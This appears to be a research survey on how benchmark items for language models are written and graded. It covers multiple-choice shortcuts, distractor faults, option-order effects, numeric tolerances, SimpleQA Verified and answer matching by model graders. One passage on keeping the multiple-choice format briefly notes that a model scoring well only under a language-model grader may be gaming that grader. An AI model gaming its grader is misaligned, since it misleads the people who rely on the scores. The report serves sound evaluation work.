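A high choices-only score shows that right and wrong options differ, but not that models use that difference when they can also see the question. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown just the options. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 questions, arranged so that the same options appear with different questions that have different right answers. For example, "the sun" and "rain" are the options for both a question about what some aerosols block and a question about what increases moisture. A model that looked only at the options would choose the same one both times. The models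 did not rely on such shortcuts when they could see the question.

A model that sees only the answer options may also succeed by inferring the question. Given 8,849 m, 8,611 m, 8,586 m and 8,516 m, it can recognise the heights of the four highest mountains and guess that the question is about the highest. This takes the same knowledge that the question was meant to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that models can often choose the right answer without seeing the question. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC, a test of grade-school science, from the options alone. The researchers then read 180 samples of written reasoning from three other models. When a model guessed the missing question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The models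 may have been trained on some of these questions, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also guess wrongly what the question was. In TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models chose the right option without the question for 83% of items, but only 6% of items had a shortcut by this definition.

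This method finds cues that current models use without special training, but it can miss cues that a model would learn from training on similar items, which Chandak and colleagues measured. For example, GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce known flaws. When given only the answer options, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

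A low score from an untrained model is therefore only weak evidence of good distractors. *SciCustom* (2026) relies partly on such evidence. A language model given the options and a simplified question, but not the scientific context, scored 22% on the generated items, close to chance.

### Faults in generated options

A good distractor must be wrong but plausible, and these two requirements conflict. In the question about Everest, more models would choose 8,848 m than the height of K2, but 8,848 m is also a defensible answer.

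Lipow and Rowe (2025), in *Not Ready for Prime Time*, had four small models write exam questions about artificial intelligence. The most common fault was that several options were defensible, even though the prompt required exactly one correct answer. One question asked which algorithm is commonly used for text classification. The reference answer was an LSTM, a type of neural network, but two of the other options, naive Bayes and support vector machines, are also common choices. The four models gave different answers to this question.

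Larger writer models also write distractors that are correct. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of MMLU-Pro items have more than one correct option, up from 10% in MMLU, and that 17% have implausible distractors, up from 7%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the reference answer is "zero" and one distractor is "does not change". Language models made these judgements and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

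Wording can also give the answer away. In Lipow and Rowe's experiment, right answers were on average 1.45 times as long as distractors, or 1.2 times when the writer models had source material. Words such as "patterns" and "quality" appeared in right answers but never in distractors, while "always" and "never" tended to appear only in distractors. The answer to 78% of the true/false questions was "true", so a model that always chose that answer would score 78%.

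*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images tend to prefer longer options when the differences between the options are subtle. This can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the right answer is the long one. Before a test is used, a simple program can compare the lengths and word frequencies of all its right and wrong options.

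The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5 7B on 31% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. On the easier ARC questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%. These are small or older models, and the two that did best on MMLU changed their answers least.

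A preference for certain positions can explain only part of this. Hanna and Feng also measured how MMLU accuracy varied with the position of the right answer. The standard deviation across positions was at most 2.3 percentage points for three of the models and 5.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Llama reasoned before answering, the figure fell to 0.8, but its answers still changed on 53% of the questions. Suzgun and colleagues moved the right answer through positions A to E in a fixed rotation. This prevents a model from gaining by always choosing A, but it doesn't make individual responses stable. Asking each four-option question in all four rotations and taking the majority answer is an established way to reduce position effects, but it requires four times as many queries.

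### Attempts at repair

Adding options lowers the expected score from guessing, but each new distractor may also be a defensible answer. If 2% of distractors are defensible and the errors are independent, about 6% of questions with three distractors will have at least one defensible distractor, compared with about 17% of questions with nine.

Lee and Son tested models with up to 100 options, asking them to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. In the harder version of the task, going from four options to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 99% to 86% and EXAONE 4.0 32B's from 81% to 14%, so the longer list separated the models far better. This design works because three spell checkers can confirm that the other 99 sentences contain no errors. Few factual questions have 99 answers that are tempting and certainly wrong. Long lists also make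 position effects worse. One model chose from the first ten options far more often than the right answer appeared there.

Adding **"none of the above"** to the options removes the guarantee that one of the other answers is right. Raman and colleagues used it to replace the right answer in 1/*n* of the questions and a distractor in the rest. Most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 points. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of 28 models on MMLU dropped by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The drop was much smaller in mathematics (14.6%) than in business ethics (48.1%), perhaps because a model can calculate a number and check whether it is listed.

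Using "None of the above" as a fix has a serious drawback for generated questions. It is the right answer only if every other option is definitely wrong, and the models that write the questions often fail to ensure this.

**Judging each option separately.** A model can also mark each option as true or false without seeing the others, passing only if it gets them all right. Tests that allow several correct options have a similar requirement. Guessing true or false at random would pass a four-option question only once in 16 attempts on average. When Chandak and colleagues tried this method on mathematics problems, one model scored about 50%, close to its 52% on free responses, but the two methods often gave different results for the same problem.

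Hanna and Feng instead had models score each option from 0 to 100 and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. This did not consistently improve accuracy. Ties determined the result on 5% of MMLU questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy also fell by 12 to 23 points on the 78 questions with an option such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge separately from the other options.

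Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-response performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This is hard to enforce with models that always reason before responding, because they can reason again once they see the options.

*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a prompt that includes examples and has the writer model explain each distractor. This produced distractors closer to human-written ones, but the model still sometimes made things up. In *Reducing Human Effort in Evaluating Small and Medium Language Models as Students* (2025), Prostakov, Hodlevskyi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate distractors from 1 (obviously wrong) to 5 (a sophisticated misconception). It rated those from small and medium-sized models well below its own, which may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

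Actual responses test distractors more directly. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, cite a guideline from education that each distractor should attract at least about 5% of test-takers, unless more than 90% of them answer correctly. They also replaced the distractors with unrelated city names, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still miss it, a person should check the item.

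Sometimes it is better to repair a question by changing the right answer. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model given only the options chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. After Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed the engine to a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer from the options alone.

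Language models can introduce new errors when they rewrite questions. The *BenchMarker* study gave GPT-5.2 a list of the writing errors in items from TruthfulQA and had it rewrite the items. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error.

### The case for keeping the format

Removing the options makes answers harder to grade. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models used as graders can be biased, inconsistent and open to manipulation. Such a grader might give a vague or confident response a higher mark than it deserves, but the wording of a response can't influence a program that compares letters. The program will also give the same marks years later, when a commercial grader model may no longer be available.

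Even critics of the format see this advantage. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-response scores, because a model that does well only when a language model grades it may be gaming the grader. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study of choices-only accuracy, recommends publishing choices-only scores but does not call for abandoning multiple-choice tests.

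Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber regard multiple choice as flawed but fixable. They would use it less to measure general ability and keep it for skills that involve choosing, such as comparing two responses. They also suggest penalising wrong answers and letting models decline to answer. If a question has *n* options and a wrong answer loses 1/(*n* − 1) of a point, the expected score from a blind guess is 1/*n* − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 1/(*n* − 1) = 0.

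These arguments are stronger for exams written by teachers than for generated tests. In the *BenchMarker* audit, tests based on student exams had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or programs. If a generated question has one short, clear answer, adding options gives the answering model extra information and the writer model more chances to make a mistake. Options are more useful when the question would be too vague without them or when nobody trusts the available graders. In those cases, distractors taken from checked facts of the same kind as the answer, such as the heights of other mountains for a question about a mountain's height, are safer than ones the writer model invents.

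## How are numeric answers specified, extracted and compared?

If a question asks for a number and shows no options, the answering model has to produce the answer, and the writer model doesn't have to invent distractors. A program can still grade the response, but instead of comparing two letters, it has to find the final number, convert it to a standard form and check whether it is close enough to the reference answer. An error at any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

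### Finding the final answer

Answering models usually explain their reasoning, so a response may contain dozens of numbers. The prompt therefore has to fix where the final one goes. Mathematics tests often ask for `\boxed{8849}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around the answer. Another convention is a set last line:

> Explain your reasoning first. Then write a last line that begins with "Answer:" and contains only one number, in metres, without commas.

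Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *GENERAL365*, required a boxed answer for the 238 of their 365 original reasoning problems that had numeric answers. They turned other answers into numbers wherever they could, and for approximate answers they recorded how many decimal places a response needed. A program graded the numeric answers and GPT-4.1 graded the rest. When people checked 1,460 of these grades, 99.6% were correct.

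A model that ignores the formatting instruction loses marks on questions it has answered correctly. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points unless the answer has the form "Answer: C", and some models have scored below random guessing for this reason. Newer models still miss formatting instructions. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts three requirements in each prompt, such as using headings and avoiding lists, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro met all three only about 66% of the time. But the benchmark excludes the easiest prompts, and putting an answer in a single box is much simpler than meeting three requirements.

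Some tests ask for a data structure instead. *scBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells, requires a JSON object with a named field for each number. This makes extraction almost trivial, but converting a value to a number can still fail. The grading program uses Python's standard conversion, which rejects "1,374,915" because of the commas.

Extraction programs also make mistakes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that read a boxed *a*² as *a*. In *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025), a checker based on formal proof wrongly rejected four answers in 300 examples. In two of these cases, the extraction tool had picked out an intermediate result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method can shift scores on MATH, the source of MATH-500, by up to 10 points.

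If responses have no fixed place for the answer, the program has to select which number to grade. The scorer in *EvoSkill* (2026) checks all the numbers in a response but ignores those between 1900 and 2100, unless the reference answer is a year or contains a lot of text. This prevents the 2023 in "reported in 2023" from counting as an answer. It could also discard a correct count of 1,950 employees, depending on how the program recognises a year.

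### Punctuation, notation and units

Even after the program extracts the right text, it can reject a correct answer because of a full stop. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, ran the audit of rewritten reference answers that Gupta and Joshi cite. She took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificial, and changed their form without changing their value. Every rejection was therefore an error, and nobody had to judge the responses by hand.

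In the default configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used grader, 93% of the wrongful rejections of correct answers came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. A few lines of clean-up code would prevent most of these. The configurations accepted anywhere from 0% to 100% of numbers in scientific notation, because some of them don't parse it.

Xin's results do not show how many marks a real model would lose, since real responses don't contain these variations in equal numbers. But test writers can easily repeat the check by running each reference answer, and a few rewrites of it, through the grader.

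Differences in notation can also make a grader reject a correct answer. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a grader that rejects (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) because the reference answer has +∞ at the end. Error rates also depend on the kind of answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one rule-based grader accepted 92% of a model's correct answers on one set of mathematics problems and 78% on another. A grader's published error rate may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on new items.

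Commas can also cause errors. A program that deletes them reads "8,849" correctly, but it turns "8,85", the German way of writing 8.85, into 885. The question writer can avoid this by asking in the prompt for only digits and a decimal point.

A grader must convert answers in different units before comparing them. When both the response and the reference answer include a unit, the grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* converts them to a common one. For example, if one gives Everest's height as 29,032 ft and the other as 8,848.86 m, the first becomes 8,848.95 m, a difference of only 9 cm. The grader's table of conversion factors also covers compound units and the shift between degrees Celsius and kelvins. The scorer in *EvoSkill* also converts words such as "million" and "billion", so that "543 million" and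 "543,000,000" match.

### Comparing expressions

Many mathematical answers are formulas. To check whether two formulas are equal, SymPy can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. This works for *x*² − 1 and (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), but with complicated formulas SymPy may fail to simplify the difference to zero even though the two are equal.

*HARDMath2* (2025), a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote during a graduate class, compares formulas numerically instead. Its grader translates both formulas from LaTeX into SymPy, gives every variable a random value between one and two, and compares the results. If *x* is 1.5, both formulas above come to 1.25. Two different formulas will rarely agree at a random point unless they agree throughout the chosen interval. For example, this method would treat *x* and |*x*| as the same, because they differ only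 when *x* is negative.

FrontierMath accepts only numbers and SymPy objects as answers so that a program can compare them. This excludes most problems that ask for a proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* also argues that such a test is still sensitive to small formatting errors. For example, if the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), "all real numbers except −4" is correct, but a program that expects symbols cannot read it. The paper's test therefore uses a language model as the grader.

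A model can also sometimes guess a short answer or reach it by faulty reasoning. Restricting the answers does not make the problems easy, though FrontierMath is no longer much of a challenge. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

A response can also equal the right answer without solving the problem. For example, if a question asks for the value of an integral, a response that restates the integral is equal to the right answer. The checker in *Beyond Theorem Proving* rejected several responses that only rearranged the problem like this. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) asks for a Python function that returns the answer. For formulas, it allows only finite combinations of standard operations and bans infinite series and numerical approximations.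 A language model checks that the code follows these rules.

Exact comparison is too strict for decimals. Another of the four answers that *Beyond Theorem Proving* wrongly rejected was 0.4667, which differs from the reference answer, 7/15, by 0.007%. An item should have a tolerance unless it needs the fraction, in which case it should ask for it.

### Three ways to define "close enough"

Let *r* be the reference answer and *x* the response. An *absolute tolerance* of ε accepts the response if

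|*x* − *r*| ≤ ε.

A *relative tolerance* of τ accepts it if

|*x* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ τ.

For *r* = 200, an absolute tolerance of 5 accepts answers from 195 to 205, and a relative tolerance of 1% accepts answers from 198 to 202.

*Significant figures* are the digits of a number counted from the first one that isn't zero. A number rounded to *n* significant figures can be off by half a unit in the last place. If *r* lies between 10^*m* and 10^(*m*+1), the matching tolerance is

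|*x* − *r*| ≤ ½ × 10^(*m* − *n* + 1).

Everest's height of 8,848.86 m has *m* = 3, so four significant figures allow an error of up to half a metre. For a fixed number of significant figures, the allowed relative error varies with the value. With three figures, it is 0.5% for 1.00 but 0.05% for 9.99.

Some graders round both numbers and check that the results are identical. This can reject an answer that is almost equal to the reference. For example, 2.449 rounds to 2.4 and 2.451 rounds to 2.5 at two significant figures, although they are less than 0.1% apart. Graders can avoid this problem by measuring how far the answer is from the reference without rounding either number.

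In *scBench*, a writer can set separate margins below and above the expected answer, or only a minimum or a maximum.

### Where a single rule fails

No one of these rules suits every number:

| Reference answer | Rule | Result | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the year 1968 | relative, 1% | accepts every year from 1949 to 1987 | exact |
| longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738° | relative, 1% | accepts points about 36 km to the east or west | absolute, in degrees |
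| 7 games | absolute, 1 | accepts 6 and 8 | exact |
| 1,374,915 cells | exact | rejects a count that is off by one | absolute, 50 |
| 0 °C | relative, any | requires division by zero | absolute |

Relative tolerance fails for years and longitudes because their zero points are conventions. An event in 1968 is no harder to date than one in 968, but a 1% tolerance allows twice the error. London lies about 0.13° west of the zero meridian, so a 1% margin on its longitude is only about 90 metres. Temperatures have the same problem. A 5% margin around 20 °C is one degree, or almost 15 degrees if the program first converts to kelvins.

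The margin allowed for a count should depend on where an error could come from. A count of a player's appearances in a season is either right or wrong. The cell count in the table comes from *SpatialBench* (2025), another test of biological data analysis, in which agents filter a large dataset and report how many cells remain. Two competent analysts may apply the filters in a different order and get slightly different totals, so a margin of 50 cells (0.004%) is reasonable.

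The environmental-science grader allows a relative error of 5%, or an absolute error of 0.05 if the reference answer is zero. It can also store more than one accepted value when the sign or a convention is open to choice. A list of accepted values is useful when, for example, a question about Everest's height doesn't say whether to include the snow. The grader could accept 8,849 m and 8,844 m, each with a margin of half a metre, and still reject 8,847 m. A single range wide enough to include both accepted values would also accept 8,847 m.

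### Choosing the size of the margin

One way to choose a margin is to calculate how much harmless rounding can change the answer. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, does this because the field's official guidelines have no suitable tolerance. The resulting margins are 1% for most types of problem, 0.5% for one type that asks for four significant figures, and 2% for radioactive decay. Decay probably needs a wider margin because its formula is exponential, so a small rounding error in the exponent can cause a larger one in the result.

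The same study checked which real mistakes these margins let through. It listed 97 errors, applied them at every difficulty level where they could occur, and calculated the wrong answer for 500 sets of input values each time. The grader missed errors that were small compared with the margin. In the hardest problems about calibrating a radiation beam, it never caught a response that left out either of two correction factors, although the official procedure requires both. A narrower margin would catch more of these errors but would also reject answers from people who round intermediate results. If applying a correction factor matters, the item should ask for that factor as a separate number.

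The margin can also affect comparisons between models. *WirelessBench* (2026), a set of problems about wireless networks, compares its usual margins with a near-exact one of 0.1%. The stricter margin lowered GPT-4o's score from 68.0% to 51.8%, while an agent that checked its calculations with software tools fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%, so the gap between them grew from 17 to 27 points. Which gap is more informative depends on whether engineers need the extra precision.

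The rounding rule can also change how models rank. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a small language model graded answers about Indian financial regulation under three rounding rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked second when numbers had to be exact, fourth with a tolerance of 0.1%, and seventh with 1%. All the models scored within about nine points of one another, so a few changed grades could move a model several places.

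A test can show such effects by reporting scores at several tolerances. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), in which 99% of the answers are numbers, does this but requires an exact value for its main score. If the reference answer is 543 million, a response of 543.1 million fails under the main score but passes at a tolerance of 0.1%. Requiring an exact value is defensible when the figure comes from a document the model can read, since the model should be able to get every digit right.

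### SimpleQA Verified

Facts recalled from memory are harder, because sources disagree and nobody can calculate the right margin. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *SimpleQA Verified*, which reduced SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to a cleaner set of 1,000. They made most of the cuts for reasons unrelated to numbers, removing questions that shared a source, questions that resembled each other (119 asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities), and questions whose sources came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. After balancing the topics and answer types, they had 1,218 questions.

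They then looked for conflicts between sources, using several models with web search as well as the web pages that SimpleQA's writers had listed. For non-numeric answers, they removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected reference answers where they could, which left 1,117 questions. For numeric answers, a language model that could run code checked whether every source's figure was within 5% of the reference answer. They dropped questions that failed this check, which left 1,073.

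The original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range written into each reference answer, which the grader, a language model, has to follow. They sorted the numeric questions as follows:

| Type of reference answer | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | none | 89 (44%) |
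| most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 (42%) |
| most quantities above 10,000 | about 5% | 12 (6%) |
| identifiers, codes and faulty values | outside the scheme | 16 (8%) |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, so with a 1% tolerance the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. A response of 8,333, which was wrong under the old instructions, is now correct.

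The categories are only a starting point. The accepted range for Lilongwe's longitude is 33.7586° to 33.8022°, which spans less than 5 km and is far narrower than 1% would allow. The length of a 1989 cycle race, 105 km, has a margin of 2 km either way, or almost 2%. A chief justice's term of one year and 161 days has a margin of one day, about the difference made by counting the first or last day.

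Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The score is an F1-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1-score is almost the same as its accuracy, and the 1.9-point rise corresponds to about 20 questions. Only about 96 questions had a margin, so if nothing else changed between the two measurements, the new ranges changed the grade on roughly a fifth of them. Removing the numeric questions with conflicting sources had raised the score by only 0.4 points.

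Finally, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models they checked answered correctly. On the remaining 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6, GPT-5 52.3 and o3 51.9 in 2025. In December of that year, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Later scores may also come from a different prompt. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has told models to give their best guess since August 2026, in a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Before this change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI retired its older scores and now reports plain accuracy instead of the F1-score.

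The 5% check can keep a question whose sources differ by more than the accepted range allows. For example, sources that give 1,000 and 1,030 pass the check, but if the reference answer is 1,000 and the margin is 1%, a model that answers 1,030 is marked wrong. The same can happen with small counts, because 30 and 31 pass the check but the scheme requires an exact match. If someone notices the conflict, they can set a wider range for that question, like the one for the cycle race.

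The allowed error also jumps at the boundaries between categories. Taken literally, the scheme allows an error of 100 for a reference answer of 10,000 and 500 for 10,001. A fixed percentage can create a threshold too. One grader in Xin's audit, with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more.

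### Rough guesses and remembered figures

A wide range of accepted answers rewards models that can only estimate a number roughly. If a model's estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10% of that value, about 8% of them will fall within 1% of the truth and about 38% within 5%. A model that always gives the exact figure scores the same with either range, so the wider range shrinks the gap between the two models. Telling models to guess makes this worse, because a model that would have declined to answer now gets some of these points.

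One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A response of 2,111,532 is off by only 46 visitors and surely deserves credit. But "about 2.1 million" also falls within the range, though it is not an exact number. A margin of 0.1% would accept 2,111,532 and reject 2.1 million. For the height of Everest, the general scheme's 1% margin would be 88 m, which covers every official height of the last 70 years.

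A narrow range has the opposite fault of rewarding a model for remembering the source that the writer happened to use. Another question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, but one model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. A margin of 1% or even 5% around 200 rejects that answer. Both are round figures for a speed that must have varied, so the rejection is little evidence of what the model knows.

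### When to fix the rounding or name the source

The better remedy depends on why the defensible answers differ. If they are the same value written with different precision, the question should specify the rounding. In the repaired Everest item, an absolute tolerance of 0.5 m around the unrounded value could replace the special grading instructions. This tolerance would accept 8,849 m, 8,848.86 m and, after conversion, 29,032 ft, but reject 8,848 m and the height of the bare rock.

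If the figures differ because organisations measured different things or used different methods, rounding doesn't help, and the question should name the organisation or the method. "According to the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions, how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018?" has one exact answer. But such a question tests knowledge of a particular publication, so it suits models that can search the web better than models answering from memory. If the number changes over time, the question should also state the date or period. Allowing a margin of error doesn't fix a wrong reference answer.

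Some quantities are estimates in every source, such as the size of a crowd or the population of an ancient city. For these, the range should cover the published estimates that an informed person would accept. If a rough guess would usually fall inside that range, the writer model should choose another question.

A writer model can propose these settings along with the question if the prompt asks for the unit, the lower and upper limits, and a reason for each limit as separate fields. The reasons matter most because a person can check one like "two surveys gave 103 km and 105 km" against the sources, but can't check a bare "±2%".

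## How are short written answers graded?

A program can grade a number by measuring how far it is from the reference answer. To grade a name, a date or a short phrase, it has to determine whether two wordings mean the same thing, such as "Joe Biden" and "Joseph Robinette Biden Jr." Test makers either list every wording they will accept or use a language model to judge whether the answers match.

### Listing the accepted answers

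Suppose an item's question is "On what date did Nepal and China jointly announce the new height of Mount Everest?" and its reference answer is "8 December 2020". Exact match rejects "December 8, 2020", so the item needs a list of accepted variants. A model can write the month in three ways (December, Dec or Dec.) and the day in two (8 or 8th), put either of them first, and include or omit a comma before the year. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 variants. Allowing an optional day of the week doubles the number, and the list would still lack "2020-12-08".

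Some variants don't belong on the list. "December 2020" is true but too vague for a question that asks for the date. "08/12/2020" means 8 December in Britain and 12 August in the United States, so a grader can't tell which date it refers to. A surname like "Biden" is enough for a question about US presidents, but not for one about members of the Biden family.

In *Return of EM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write such lists for two older sets of questions. Their prompts contained eight worked examples for each type of answer, such as dates, quantities and people. The table shows how often four grading methods agreed with human verdicts on responses from five question-answering systems.

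| A response counts as right if | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| it is identical to a reference answer | 39% | 34% |
| it contains a reference answer | 84% | 87% |
| it contains an answer from the longer list | 88% | 93% |
| InstructGPT judges that it matches | 88% | 95% |

Exact match did so badly mainly because four of the five systems answered in whole sentences. The longer lists did almost as well as the language model. Writing the lists for Natural Questions cost a one-time $1.93, while grading with InstructGPT cost about $0.50 for each answering model, so the lists were cheaper from the fourth model on.

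A response can also contain the reference answer and still be wrong. For the question of who wins the final fight in the film *Real Steel*, the reference answer is Zeus. One response mentioned Zeus but named his opponent, Atom, as the winner. A program that only looks for "Zeus" would accept this response, and the human annotator did accept it, but InstructGPT rejected it. InstructGPT made odder mistakes, though, such as accepting "Jack Nicklaus" when the reference answer was "Gary Player".

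### Answer matching

In answer matching, a language model receives the question, the reference answer and the response. Chandak and colleagues instruct this grader to judge only whether the response matches the reference answer in the context of the question, not whether the response is correct. A matching response must contain at least as much information as the reference answer, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference answer "dog", but the response "dog" doesn't match the reference answer "Labrador". Numbers may differ by less than 1%. The grader can reason in writing before returning a 1 or a 0 between two tags, so that a program can read the result.

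A *judge without a reference* is given only the question and the response, and must use its own knowledge to decide whether the response is right. Chandak and colleagues adapted their prompt for this task but left in the 1% rule, which refers to a "ground truth" that the judge isn't given.

Grading a short answer is much easier for a model when it has a reference answer to compare against, because it only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. Without a reference, it has to know the answer or work it out, so a model that couldn't have answered the question has little basis for rejecting a plausible response.

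### Agreement with correct grades

Chandak and colleagues compared these methods by how often each gave the same verdict as a trusted grader. Simple percentages can mislead here. If 70% of responses are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the correct grades 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used *Scott's π*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), with *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

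*P*ₒ is the share of responses on which the two graders agree, and *m* is the average of the shares they accept. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the grader that accepts everything, *m* is 0.85, *P*ₑ is 0.745, and π is −0.18. If two graders each accept 70% of the responses and agree on 90% of them, π is 0.76.

The first comparison used the hardest level of MATH, where a rule-based program could supply the correct grades. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions.

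| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| multiple choice | 0.26 |
| marking each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching answers | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching answers | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion. A program hardly ever misreads a letter, so the value for multiple choice instead shows that picking the right option is a poor guide to whether the model can produce that answer unaided. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free response.

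No program can grade most answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses to each test by hand, using web search and calculators. The responses came from four models. The researchers then kept only the questions that work without multiple-choice options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

The results resembled those for MATH. When comparing answers with a reference, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

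This is good evidence that language models can match answers, but weaker evidence that the grades are correct. The human graders also compared each response with the reference answer, using nearly the same rules as the matcher, including the 1% margin. If a reference answer was wrong, the humans and the matcher would have made the same mistake. A judge that worked without the reference and spotted the error would have been marked down for it.

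### Scores and rankings without options

Removing the answer options lowered scores on the GPQA Diamond subset by more than 20 points, and the best models in the study reached only 60%. Blind guessing explains less than half of this drop. Correcting for it lowers a score of 80% on four-option questions to 73%, which leaves about 13 of the 20 points unexplained by guessing.

Some models also changed rank when they had to write their own answers. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. With only 126 questions, a score near 60% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of more than four points, so small changes in rank there mean little. The rankings hardly changed when DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B was used as the matcher to grade the same responses,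 and none of the differences were statistically significant.

Those three matchers have downloadable weights, which partly addresses the concern that a commercial grader may be withdrawn. They are also cheap to run, and with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher, the whole evaluation could cost less than a multiple-choice one.

The larger problem is that more than half the questions were lost, and not evenly across subjects. In MMLU-Pro, law, psychology and history lost the most, while subjects with numeric answers kept more of their questions. A free-response version of an old test therefore covers a different mix of knowledge than the original. A writer model can avoid this by writing questions that can be answered without options.

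### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

A grader that returns only 1 or 0 treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, uses three grades instead. A response is *correct* if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. It is *not attempted* if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

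The grader's prompt explains these grades with examples, several of them about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| gives both names in lower case and in the other order | correct |
| gives both names but adds that it is unsure | correct |
| gives both names and their dates of birth | correct |
| gives both names and adds "Susan" | incorrect |
| offers Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect |
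| gives only "Malia" | incorrect |
| gives "Malia" and says it is unsure of the other name | not attempted |

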